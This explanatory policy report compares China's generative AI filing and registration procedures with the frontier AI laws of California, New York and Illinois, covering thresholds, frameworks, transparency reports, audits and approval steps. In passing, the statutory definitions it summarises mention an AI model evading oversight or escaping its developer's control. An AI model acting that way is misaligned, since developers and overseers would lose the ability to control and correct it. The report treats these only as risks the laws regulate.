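# Compliance burden under China's generative AI rules and US state frontier AI laws

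## What do China and the American states regulate, and why are they compared?

China and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have written binding rules for companies that build or offer advanced artificial intelligence. The Chinese rules apply mainly to services offered to the public in China, such as chatbots and image generators. The state laws apply to the developers of the most powerful models, the trained systems that such products run on.

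The two sets of rules are compared because of a political argument in the United States. Opponents of AI safety laws often say that such laws would give China the lead in AI, and their argument depends on what Chinese law requires of Chinese developers.

### China's rules

The main Chinese regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online content. It has written its AI rules one at a time, each for a particular kind of system. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) traces the series back to non-binding policy guidance from 2021 that proposed a state registry of algorithms.

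The algorithm recommendation provisions, in force since March 2022, made registration a legal duty for systems that choose, rank or push content to users, such as news feeds. The deep synthesis provisions extended that duty to AI-generated images, video and voices in January 2023. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and are still in force more than three years later. They extended the rules to large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and other generative AI, and a second, more demanding filing procedure developed around them. Since September 2025, the content-labelling measures have required providers to mark AI-generated material with both visible labels and data embedded in the file. All four instruments bind companies, although they rank below laws passed by the national legislature.

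The duty to file applies to any service with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", a public-opinion service for short. The regulations do not define these terms exactly, but Pi and colleagues found that in practice they cover every AI service open to the Chinese public, including programming interfaces that users can reach, whether the developer is Chinese or foreign. By November 2025 the algorithm registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other bodies. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and generative technology supplied to business clients another 20%. About three quarters of the registrants had registered only one algorithm, so the duty falls on small firms as well as large ones.

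### The three state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states supply many of the binding rules, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). California was the first state to regulate the most advanced models, enacting the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

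New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. Most of the amendments brought it into line with SB 53, as the law firm Cooley explains in its client note *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

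Illinois came third. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and the act goes beyond the other two by requiring a yearly audit by an independent outside party, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So does the duty to publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

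As of 6 December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York has opened registration for developers that must register by 1 January, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports, but the RAISE Act does not yet bind anyone.

| Date | China | American states |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithm recommendation provisions take effect | |
| January 2023 | Deep synthesis provisions take effect | |
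| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures take effect | |
| September 2025 | Content-labelling measures take effect | California enacts SB 53 (29 September) |
| 19 December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act amendments |
| 6 July 2026 | | Illinois's governor signs the Illinois Act |
| 1 January 2027 | | RAISE Act and Illinois Act take effect |
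| 1 January 2028 | | Illinois framework and audit duties begin |

Whom the state laws cover depends on two definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have some duties, but large frontier developers have heavier ones.

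The same thresholds appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the engrossed text (the version that had passed one chamber) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's thresholds may change, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

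Neither threshold depends on a company's nationality. New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a Chinese company with a large enough model and enough revenue would come under it by offering that model there. Likewise, an American company comes under the CAC's rules by opening a chatbot to the Chinese public. It is less clear whether New York's attorney general could collect a penalty from a company in Hangzhou.

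Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three laws together. Levi and colleagues place the Illinois Act in an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine regard the three as substantially harmonized and as a de facto national standard. The definitions, at least, support the second view, because they match almost word for word across the three laws. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few developers of frontier models could realistically stay out of all three.

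### Different aims

The CAC is mainly concerned with what a service shows or tells the public. The required safeguards for recommendation systems focus on bias, manipulation and users' freedom to choose, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. The developer of a large model must also submit lists of blocked keywords. Pi and colleagues describe the system as gatekeeping because a company must complete the procedure before entering the market. The system also has a promotional side, as Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

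California's SB 53 targets a much narrower class of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition does not cover a chatbot that repeats a banned political claim, which the CAC does regulate.

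The Chinese and American rules also differ in who receives the information. A Chinese provider gives the authorities a detailed file, but the public sees little more than the provider's name, the product, and the algorithm's type and purpose. A large American developer must publish its framework on its own website, though it may redact it to protect trade secrets and security. The legislature stated that it intended SB 53 to "create more transparency" while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three state laws, treats transparency as their common core and calls it the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

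The contrast between services and models is slightly oversimplified, though. China's newer procedure for large models also examines the model itself, including its training data and the safety measures around it. The state laws attach several duties to a model's release, when it becomes something like a product. The two sets of rules differ in emphasis and in the harms each government set out to prevent.

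### The race argument

Opponents of American rules argue that the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI, and that the American lead is short. They say a safety law makes developers spend time, money and skilled staff on compliance while Chinese developers face no such burden, so each new American rule shrinks that lead. They add that the rules may not even improve safety, because the dangerous system could then come from a Chinese company that no American legislature can regulate.

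This argument depends on the American lead being short. In mid-2026, independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. A law that delayed American releases by a quarter would take up a large share of that gap, but the argument would be very weak if the delay were only an afternoon.

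Whether state laws slow American companies is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what those companies would have released without SB 53. The claim that Chinese companies are unregulated is much easier to check, because China publishes its rules and, since August 2022, the CAC has periodically published batches of approved registrations. Pi and colleagues found the first entry for DeepSeek in the June 2024 batch, before the company's language model drew wide attention in January 2025. The entry shows that one of China's best-known AI developers went through a mandatory state procedure, but not how much work the filing took or whether it delayed anything.

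Taken literally, "Chinese firms run free" is false. The Chinese burden could still be lighter than the American one, or it could fall on public chatbots and not on the training of powerful models. A heavier burden in China would not show that American laws impose no burden, because an American developer could lose time complying with SB 53 whatever its Chinese rivals have to file. The comparison can test only the claim about relative advantage, that China gains because its developers have less to do.

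The outcome matters because Congress could remove the state laws altogether, a step known as preemption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws at odds with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The dispute was still open at the end of November, when a privacy group was still opposing every federal attempt at preemption (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

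### What counts as compliance burden

"Burden" can mean a form, a fine or a six-month wait, and people who argue about it often mean different things, so it helps to first separate obligations by timing. A pre-release obligation is anything the law requires a developer to do before or at the moment it makes a model or service available. The definition includes the moment of release because SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report, a public document about the new model, on the day of release. A developer that prepares the report while finishing the model need not delay the release.

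Rules also work differently in practice than on paper. Prabhakar and colleagues' method for comparing national AI policies covers only what the documents provide and does not estimate enforcement. This limitation is especially important for China, where Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify the detailed files they receive. A demanding rule that officials check lightly may burden companies less than a modest rule that a prosecutor takes seriously.

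With that in mind, the burden comes down to six questions.

1. Whom do the rules cover? China's registry already holds thousands of providers, most of them small. The heavier state duties begin at $500 million in revenue.
2. Does the developer need permission? A Chinese provider that fails to complete its filing may be unable to launch. SB 53 contains no approval step. New York's law is harder to classify: a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file, but the items listed for that statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts, with no test of the model.
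3. What must the developer prepare? The fair measure is the work it would not have done anyway. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, much of SB 53's cost to them lies in raising those documents to a legal standard and then being answerable for them.
4. How often does the duty recur? Some duties attach to each new model or service, and others to the calendar. A company that releases six models a year meets the per-model kind six times, but Illinois's audit comes once a year however many it releases.
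5. How long does compliance take, and what does it cost? Delay and expense need separate answers. A company with billions in revenue can hire more lawyers, but it cannot buy back three months, and the race argument is mostly about months.
6. What follows a failure? SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. A Chinese provider can lose the right to offer the service at all, which for a company with one product could be the end of the business.

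## What must an American developer do before releasing a frontier model?

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to have a published frontier AI framework and to post a transparency report on a new model by the time customers can use it. A smaller company with a frontier model has to post only a short version of the report. Neither has to wait for a government review before releasing the model.

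### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must put its framework into practice and comply with it, as well as publish it. According to the statute's text in AGORA, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and applying the thresholds that show whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
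3. reducing the risks that those assessments reveal;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) against tampering and theft;
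8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone;
9. running the internal governance that makes sure all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The list sets the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides what to say about each. For instance, a developer must describe its capability thresholds but chooses where to set them. One company might treat a model as dangerous once it could give a biology student real help in making a weapon, and another only once it could lead an amateur through every step, yet both would have covered the subject. How detailed a framework must be is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists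 that question among the early choices that will shape California's handling of AI risk for years.

The duty to publish a framework can arise months before a model's release, because under the statute's wording a company with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a client alert written before the governor signed the bill, put the deadline a little later, at the first deployment of a covered model after 1 January 2026. The difference matters only to a newcomer, since an established developer will already have a framework online when its next model is ready. Large frontier developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

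### The transparency report

The transparency report is the duty that recurs with each model. A developer must produce one for every new frontier model and every substantially modified version of an existing one.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include seven items in the report, most of which would appear on an ordinary product page: the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

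A large frontier developer must also summarise four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out on the model under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

These summaries take more work because someone must first do the assessments. The entry on outside evaluators may be short, though. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using them but does not clearly require it to use any, so a developer that did all its own testing could apparently just say so.

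The report is due "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the model, so same-day publication is enough. The statute defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes opening a chatbot to the public, selling access through an API and posting the weights for download. It does not include giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing, so a company can run weeks of external evaluation before the report is due.

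The statute does not define a "substantially modified version", but it requires the developer's framework to explain how the company decides that a change is large enough to need new disclosure. A developer that updates its models every few weeks therefore has considerable influence over how often it reports.

SB 53 also lets developers include the required information in a larger document, and it lists system cards and model cards as examples. AI companies usually publish these reports on a model's testing, behaviour and limits when they release it. A company whose system card already covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control has most of the material and mainly needs to check that nothing on the two lists is missing. If it redacts the published version, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted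 version for five years.

### What SB 53 leaves to the developer, and what still binds

SB 53 has no approval step and provides for no government test of the model. It sets no waiting period between publication of the report and release, and no agency can hold up the release while it studies the report. The law also names no benchmark that a model must pass and no level of risk above which a model may not be released. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state as choosing transparency and disclosure over control or restrictions on capability.

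Under the reporting rules alone, a developer could publish an assessment that finds a serious risk and release the model the same day, though its own framework may prevent the release.

Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until testers have tried and failed to break the safeguards. SB 53 makes that promise a legal duty. If the company releases the model without those tests, the attorney general can sue it for failing to comply with its framework. Such tests take weeks, so the law enforces a delay before release, although the company chose its length.

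SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not misstate how far it has followed its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only large frontier developers face the act's civil penalty, so the act does not fine smaller developers for failing to report or for making false statements.

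The burden of the law therefore depends on how much a company has promised. A specific framework gives the attorney general more to enforce than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague. A company can also loosen its framework. The law does not require advance notice of a change, so a developer could apparently drop a commitment, release the model under the new version, and publish its reasons within the 30 days. Having to explain publicly why it weakened a safety promise just before a launch may seriously deter a company with large business customers, but only because of the risk to its reputation.

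Singer and colleagues describe the approach of SB 53 as "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can then check their claims. The verification part is less developed. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

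### Models that stay inside the company

Even if it releases nothing, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, but the developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing.

Companies use their models internally before releasing them, for instance to write code or run experiments, and a model with access to the developer's own systems could do harm there. The framework must therefore cover the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight. Because the summaries are due on a regular schedule, a company that tests a powerful model internally for half a year would normally report its internal risks to the state at least once before publishing anything about the model.

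The statute keeps these summaries confidential by exempting them from California's public records law and limiting access to officials with a specific need to know. It gives those officials no power to halt the internal use. It also prescribes no method for the assessments, so a summary can be only as thorough as the work the company commits to in its framework.

New York and Illinois have nearly the same rule, except that a developer needs the agreement of the state body that receives the summaries to depart from the three-month schedule.

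### What New York and Illinois add

The amended RAISE Act repeats California's ten subjects, seven items and four summaries almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports identical, and they nearly are. California requires the framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each subject, while the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A single document written to the New York standard should satisfy both states, but New York's officials will have a better argument than California's against a vague document.

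New York also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to administer the act. The office may write rules and consider further reporting or publication duties, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly. A developer therefore cannot yet know its full burden in New York, but the additional duties that the act mentions all concern information and would be a weak basis for an approval procedure. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, since the only regulations SB 53 authorises it to make would let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's.

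New York's disclosure statement is the closest thing to a licence in any of the three laws. A large frontier developer needs a current one on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and it must pay its share of the office's running costs. A privately held company must name everyone who holds 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company need name only holders of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the details change materially.

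The act states no ground for the office to refuse a complete statement. A statement covers the developer, who does not need a new one for each model it releases. A developer without a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois has a similar disclosure statement, with a fee and yearly renewal, and it requires large developers to provide the four risk summaries in a machine-readable format. It is uncertain when its transparency reports must start. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly sets a date of 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit but none for the reports, which suggests that they begin when the act takes effect in 2027. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed, puts the reports in 2028 as well. The date matters little to a company that already publishes a report for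 California, since it would have to change little besides the file format.

Illinois's yearly outside audit is a larger addition. A company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer gets at least 90 days before the duty applies. The company and its auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

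The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The report also describes any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Developers do not have to wait for the auditor before releasing a model, and the auditor does not certify any model as safe. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois Act to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to draw its own conclusions. The audit could still change what developers do before a release, because a framework has to cover the decision to deploy, and an auditor who can read the internal records can find out whether the promised review took place or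 someone wrote it up afterwards.

The three laws' duties up to the point of release, along with the yearly audit, compare as follows.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 on the plain text; from 2028 according to McDermott |
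| Summarise risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| File a disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Obtain approval for a model | No | No | No |

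### The heavier duties that fell away

Legislators in California and New York had first passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 passed both chambers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Moses, its main provisions would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut a model down promptly, carry out safety testing and undergo a yearly third-party audit. Testing would have had to happen before release, and the bill would also have held developers accountable for potential harm, according to The Hill.

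SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models, whereas SB 53 requires them to report on whatever assessments their own frameworks provide for. Fisher Phillips describes this change as replacing prescriptive engineering mandates with standardised disclosure, and saw it as the reason the governor was more likely to sign the new bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, is more critical, arguing that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 and that the state gave up safety and liability provisions to get it passed.

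New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. According to the Institute for Law & AI, which defended the bill, developers that spend at least $100 million on training would have had two main duties. They would have had to publish a safety and security protocol and put "appropriate" safeguards in place against "unreasonable" risks that their models would cause a disaster, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

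Besides requiring safeguards, the bill prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). None of the three enacted laws contains such a ban. Developers still would not have needed official approval, but they would have had to judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, knowing that the attorney general might later persuade a court that it was. With almost no case law on the technology, a company would have been less sure of meeting that standard than of completing a form, and some developers would probably have held models back while they gathered more evidence. Supporters could fairly answer that the bill was meant to hold back dangerous models.

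When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote in an accompanying memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments repealed the original article, including the ban. New York had also planned to require audits, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of that requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

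### California's new laws on auditors

California took up AI audits again in 2026 but this time did not require them. On 9 September, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who check AI systems.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for them by 1 January 2028, and must consider technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, expressly does not require a developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. The main benefit for a developer is that, if someone sues over harm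 from a model, an audit performed to one of the recognised standards is relevant evidence, although it does not settle the case.

AB 1405 places its burden on auditors. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in the state without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid financial ties that could impair their independence, and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Illinois will have required audits for a full year by then, so its first audits will take place before California has a registry of qualified auditors.

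California may go further. Moses reports that Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 directing agencies to speed up the two audit laws. Agencies must also draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required audits and a shutdown capability. Moses says the verifiers' criteria are due on 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, possibly because of the order. The recommendations will not bind developers by themselves, and Moses notes that new California statutes usually take effect only in the following January.

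## What must a Chinese developer do before opening a service to the public?

A Chinese developer normally has to complete two filings before opening its own chatbot to the public. The first, the algorithm filing, is mostly paperwork. For the second, the generative AI filing, officials test the service, and the developer waits for them to accept the filing before launching. A company whose product only calls a model that someone else has already filed can use a lighter procedure called local registration. Most of these requirements developed in practice, and they are much stricter than the text of the Interim Measures suggests.

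### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the provider of a public-opinion service to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions". The provider must also file its algorithm under the 2022 algorithm recommendation provisions, and change or cancel that filing when necessary.

The 2022 provisions give a provider ten working days after it starts offering a service to file its algorithm, so on the wording alone, a company could apparently open a chatbot before filing. The filing must include the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise infers from the deadline that the drafters intended a simple registration after launch. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the Chinese technology newsletter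 and podcast ChinaTalk, read the official documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had all guided AI companies through the process.

The security assessment requirement is less clear, because Article 17 does not name the provisions it refers to. Rules from 2018 already required assessments of online services with public opinion properties. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a note by 李 and 徐 for a Chinese law firm, quotes the rules' definition of these services, which covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video and live streaming. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time is not obviously any of these, but the definition ends with a catch-all for other services that give the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people for a particular activity.

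The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures referred to an older assessment for new technologies that also involved the police. The final text refers only to "relevant state provisions". One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that companies were bound to be confused when more than one kind of security assessment existed.

App stores had started to enforce the earlier rules before the Interim Measures took effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023, about two weeks beforehand, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The operator cited the deep synthesis provisions and told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. A small developer could therefore lose its main route to customers without any regulator contacting it.

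The second filing, a separate procedure for large models, developed later and runs alongside the older algorithm filing. Chinese lawyers call this a "dual" system. Pi and colleagues found that the offline part of the newer procedure, which involves repeated consultations and tests at the local CAC office, still has no explicit legal basis. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had started first and that "formal law-making may follow later".

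### The two filings, step by step

A company completes the algorithm filing entirely online. It first registers itself with its business licence, its legal representative's identity papers, and proof that it employs the person responsible for the algorithm. After officials approve these details, the company describes where the data comes from, how the model is built, what the algorithm is for and how the company limits its risks. It must also explain where users will encounter the algorithm in the product, how many people use the product each month and how it protects minors.

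Officials mainly check whether the file is in order. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed considered this filing relatively easy and largely a formality, and for many products the process ends there. A company may still have to file more than once for the same model. Baidu filed ERNIE once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and again as "technology support" for products it sells to businesses.

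A public chatbot or image generator then has to go through the generative AI filing. It is not entirely clear who starts it. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that the company applies, and others that the CAC asks for the second filing after seeing the first. A local government guide, the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, has the company approach the provincial CAC office itself and collect a form. The company then prepares a file whose main parts are:

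- a security assessment report;
- the service agreement and privacy policy for users;
- the rules that its staff follow when they label training data;
- a list of keywords that the service blocks;
- a set of questions for testing the model.

The company writes the assessment report itself. Under the CAC's 2024 technical requirements, translated in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers must carry out a safety assessment by a set method and submit the report when they file. A national standard replaced that document as the practical benchmark in 2025. The company first assesses its own service and officials then test it, but commentators sometimes combine these two steps under the term "government security assessment".

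The company must open accounts for the authorities to use in those tests. Guangdong province asks for two kinds, one with the company's moderation rules switched on and one with them off. The second presumably lets testers see the model's unfiltered output.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If either falls short, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model to address the office's comments, then resubmits. Bit Wise reports that this can take several rounds of fine-tuning, or further training, before the model's answers satisfy the CAC. Unlike a disclosure duty, this procedure can require a company to change its model when an official objects.

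Who runs the tests seems to vary. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the tests to other organisations, which they did not name. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices test anything or only forward the papers to Beijing. According to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, the provincial office in Guangdong does run tests, and the national CAC then reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A service that fails at the national level has to start the filing again.

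If the national CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number. Once the service is running, the provider must display the filed model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Pi and colleagues found that some app stores now refuse to list a new AI app without an algorithm filing number, so a developer may need one to reach iPhone or Android users.

The test for whether a product is "public-facing" is unclear in borderline cases. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret the term broadly and sometimes count products meant only for business customers as public-facing.

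### Local registration for applications built on a filed model

Many companies that offer AI to the public have no model of their own. A travel agency's app, for example, might include an assistant that sends each question to a large developer's model and displays the answer. If that model already has a filing number, the agency can register the assistant with its local CAC office. The agency then receives a "launch number", which it must display in the same way.

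Registration is easier mainly because the agency does not have to submit a security assessment report. In Guangdong, it must still provide the other documents and the test accounts, which the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology lists for both procedures. Pi and colleagues nevertheless describe registration in general as streamlined record-keeping that requires no substantive approval beforehand.

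A company can use the registration route only if it does not modify the filed model. It can still write its own prompts, design its own interface and arrange the model's work into steps, according to *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* by AppInChina, a company that handles such filings for clients. Attaching a database from which the model draws its answers is a borderline case, and AppInChina advises applicants to ask their local CAC first.

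A company that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy will probably need the full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. On that reading, a startup that downloads a Chinese model and offers it to the public from its own servers cannot rely on the original developer's filing number. AppInChina earns money from filings, so it has some reason to take a cautious view, but its distinction matches the CAC's, which reserves local registration for products that directly call a filed model's capabilities.

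| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | Provider of a recommendation, deep synthesis or generative AI service | Developer opening its own model to the public | Company whose public application calls a filed model |
| Where the company applies | National online system | Provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | Local CAC office |
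| Assessment report | Self-assessment on a CAC template | Longer report covering data and model security | None |
| Official review | Mostly a check of the paperwork | Document review and testing, with resubmission if the service falls short | Lighter, though Guangdong asks for test accounts |
| Result | Algorithm filing number | Generative AI filing number | Launch number |

### Is the generative AI filing a licence?

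The CAC calls the procedure a filing (*bei'an*). Two of the best-known scholars of Chinese AI policy have given nearly opposite answers on whether it is a licence in practice. The question matters to the race argument because licensing lets the state hold back a product, whereas under registration the state only learns that the product exists.

Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observation that many AI firms need only register their security assessment filings with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launching a public service. It also quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

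The lawyers' accounts mostly support Sheehan. They describe officials who test a product before launch and can keep it offline if they dislike what they find. Sheehan commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, so it is not a wholly independent check on his view, but the evidence comes from the lawyers. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, which complicates the word "licence". If the model does not pass, the company adjusts it and tries again, although some get stuck repeating this for a long time.

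Repeated retuning can be as hard on a developer as a formal refusal, which it could at least show its investors and perhaps challenge. A developer in its fourth round of retuning has neither a product on the market nor a decision, and Article 17 gives no standard by which it could argue that it has done enough.

The interviews are more than two years old, and Bit Wise warned that the procedure was changing constantly, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2026, Pi and colleagues classified the system as pre-market approval and considered it illegal to operate without a number. Their study can show that the CAC has a veto, but not how carefully the CAC uses it. The procedure in Guangdong gives that veto to two levels of government.

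*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the CAC as "approving applications". An article in Lawfare goes further and calls registration "a survival condition" for a model in the Chinese market. That fits a company whose income depends on a public chatbot, but it is too broad if it means every model, because the Interim Measures don't cover research systems or internal tools.

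The lawyers' guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down unfiled public services, particularly those with many users or illegal content. This suggests that some unfiled services are already running. A small developer may be able to operate unnoticed for a while, but the risk of being taken down grows as it gains users.

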